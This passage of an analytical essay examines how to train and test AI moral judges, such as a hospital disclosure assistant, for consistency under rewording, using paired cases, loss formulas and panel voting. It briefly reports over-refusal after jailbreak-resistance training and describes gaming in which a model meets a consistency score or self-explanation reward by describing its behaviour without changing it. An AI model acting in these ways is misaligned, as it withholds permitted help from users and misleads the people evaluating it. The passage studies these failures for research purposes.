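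### Which kind of consistency improved

The paper's title claims that consistency is not validity, and its results support a modest version of that claim, which is that a model can become much steadier under reordering without judging better. The results do not show that steadiness made the model worse. The researchers did not train a version without the tie rule, so something else may have caused the fall in order flips. They trained each design only once, although two variants of the training produced the same split between order flips and the other measures.

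They count siding with the narrator as a test of validity, but it also tests consistency, because each advice post comes in two versions, one told by each party to the quarrel. A model that sides with the narrator both times has contradicted itself if only one party is right. The training therefore improved one kind of consistency and left another almost unchanged. That is a stronger reason for caution than the result on the fables, because choosing a fable's intended moral partly tests reading comprehension.

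De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to accept the premise in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. The four chosen examples fit this explanation, since they made the model both more direct and more accepting of the user's framing. The researchers did not test whether the two tendencies rise together during training.

The advice posts also show that comparing only the wording of two verdicts can mislead a tester. A model that answers "the narrator is right" both times looks perfectly consistent, but the right answer for one version is usually wrong for the other, so the wording should change.

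### Ignoring the facts that matter

Suppose a hospital tests three judges that choose between telling a patient now and delaying. In half of its paired cases, the two versions are equivalent. In the other half, a decisive fact changes and the right verdict reverses. The third judge is right 90% of the time, with independent errors:

| Judge | Same verdict on an equivalent pair | Both verdicts right on an opposed pair |
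|---|---|---|
| Always delays | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Right 90% of the time | 82% | 81% |

The judge that ignores the patient scores higher than the one that is usually right when they are tested only on equivalent pairs. A developer who selects or trains models on such pairs can therefore make the assistant worse.

Something similar happened when Irpan and colleagues trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The training examples were all requests the model should refuse. Afterwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of the disguised requests in one test, down from 67.8%. But it also answered only 73.1% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.1%. The researchers had left out examples of harmless requests so they could compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would solve the problem.

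Careless pairing can have a similar effect. Suppose a program that writes paraphrases drops a patient's written request to hear no bad news before her daughter's wedding. The two versions are no longer equivalent, but the penalty treats them as if they were. Let a be the assistant's score for telling her now without the request and b its score with the request, where the right scores are 1 and 0. Training minimises

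(a − 1)² + b² + λ × (a − b)²

and the best fit leaves a gap between the two scores of

a − b = 1 ÷ (1 + 2λ)

With no penalty, the gap is 1. With λ at 4, it shrinks to one ninth, and the scores are about 0.56 and 0.44. The assistant still gives the right verdict in both cases, but only by a small margin, so a trivial change elsewhere in the file could reverse either one.

The remedy is to train on opposed pairs as well. For the patient's written request, the loss is

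−log P(tell now | no request) − log P(delay | request)

An assistant that ignores the request gives "tell now" the same probability in both cases. Its lowest possible loss is about 1.39, when that probability is one half. An assistant that gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9 in each case has a loss of 0.21. Here the assistant can reduce its loss below 1.39 only by responding to the difference between the cases.

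Pres and colleagues call this kind of requirement an equivariance, meaning that a specified change in the input should produce a specified change in the output. In their example, which concerns facts rather than morals, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should also start to reject the statement that the Meiji era was feudal.

Opposed pairs have their own weaknesses. Someone must decide which facts reverse the verdict, and the assistant's three components would disagree about many of them. A model can also learn a shortcut, such as delaying whenever a file mentions a wedding. The training set therefore needs cases where the same words appear but don't change the verdict, such as a file that mentions a wedding held last year.

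Weng and colleagues include both halves in their test of safety judges. They point out that a judge that ignored the written policy would pass the rewording half but fail the half that makes the policy more lenient. They also combine the results into a single score from 0 to 1, on which the four small models ranged from 0.03 to 0.70. This score guards less well than the full test against judges that ignore the policy, because for the change to a lenient policy it counts only the share of flips that go in the right direction, not the number of flips. A judge that changed one verdict in 200, in the right direction, would get full marks on that part, so training a model to maximise the score could produce one that hardly uses the policy.

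Requiring a model to act as it describes itself does not solve the problem either. *Self-CTRL* (2026) presents a form of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between a model's behaviour and its explanations. The developer can adjust the behaviour, the explanations, or both. If the developer adjusts only the explanations, an assistant that delays the news for patients scanned on a Friday could earn a perfect score by saying that it does, without changing how it treats them.

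### Training the components or the whole

Most of this evidence comes from training one model and testing that same model, so it applies most directly to the components of a combined judge. If three components vote between two options and flip independently, reducing each component's flip rate from 14.3% to 6.6%, as the tournament did for order flips, would reduce the panel's flip rate from 5.5% to 1.2% when the original vote is unanimous. When the original vote is split, the panel's rate would fall from 23.1% to 12.0%. The gain would be smaller if the remaining flips tended to coincide.

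Training each component separately suits a panel of moral theories because the theories differ on which cases are equivalent, so each component needs its own pairs. *MoralReason* (2025) comes close to this design. It trains a separate copy of one small model for each moral framework and tests whether each copy applies its framework to new scenarios. But a model can apply its framework well on average and still change its verdict when someone rewords the case.

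Training every component with the same kind of reward could also make them more alike. In the tournament, the model came to use "must" and "should" more often under all five frameworks, and 86 per cent of the stylistic features moved in the same direction whichever framework the prompt assigned. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues find no sign that the model settled on one school of ethics, and Kantian vocabulary even declined under the Kantian prompts. Still, five components trained this way might all be equally ready to accept a user's framing, and voting among them would not correct a shared fault.

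Pres and colleagues describe a requirement for groups of users with different values that could limit this convergence. A model should answer members of one group alike, but where two groups' principles conflict, its answer to one group should not follow the other's principles. The developer of a moral panel could treat each theory as a group. Training would then reward the rules and care components for disagreeing where their theories conflict.

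The alternative is to train on the combined output. In the assistant's first example, telling the patient now led delay by 19 points to 18. Suppose a rewording lowers the rules component's score for telling by two points and raises the care component's score by two. The total stays at 19, so a penalty on the combined score is zero, while penalties on the separate components add up to 2² + 2² = 8. Training on the combined score would therefore leave both component errors uncorrected, which is efficient as long as nothing else changes. If an engineer later fixes the care component so that the rewording no longer raises its score, the same rewording will cut the total for telling to 17, and delay will win with 18.

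When the components vote instead of scoring, unanimous cases provide little signal for whole-system training, because no single component's vote can change the verdict. Most of the signal comes from divided votes, which could be an advantage because the panel's verdict flips most often there. But the training might also make the panel steady by making its components agree, for example if the developer taught each one to copy the majority verdict, and the panel would then no longer contain rival theories.

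There seems to be no published evidence for training a whole panel to be consistent. The nearest experiment is a small simulation by Ecoffet and Lehman, in which the combined agent almost stopped telling pointless lies when each theory's estimates were trained on the agent's actual behaviour. This shows that a component can need training that accounts for the aggregation rule.

A developer can also enforce consistency on the whole panel without training it. Pres and colleagues mention discarding a model's answers during use if they break a consistency rule. The hospital could run each case in two wordings and refer the patient to a clinician whenever the verdicts differ. This would at least double the number of queries and would miss an assistant that gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

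Miller and Rachmilevitch's theorem implies that a developer who trains only the components needs to test the combined judge again afterwards. The tournament results are a practical reason to do so, because the same training made the model steadier when it judged dilemmas but less steady when it compared arguments, and each component does both in a panel that debates before it votes.
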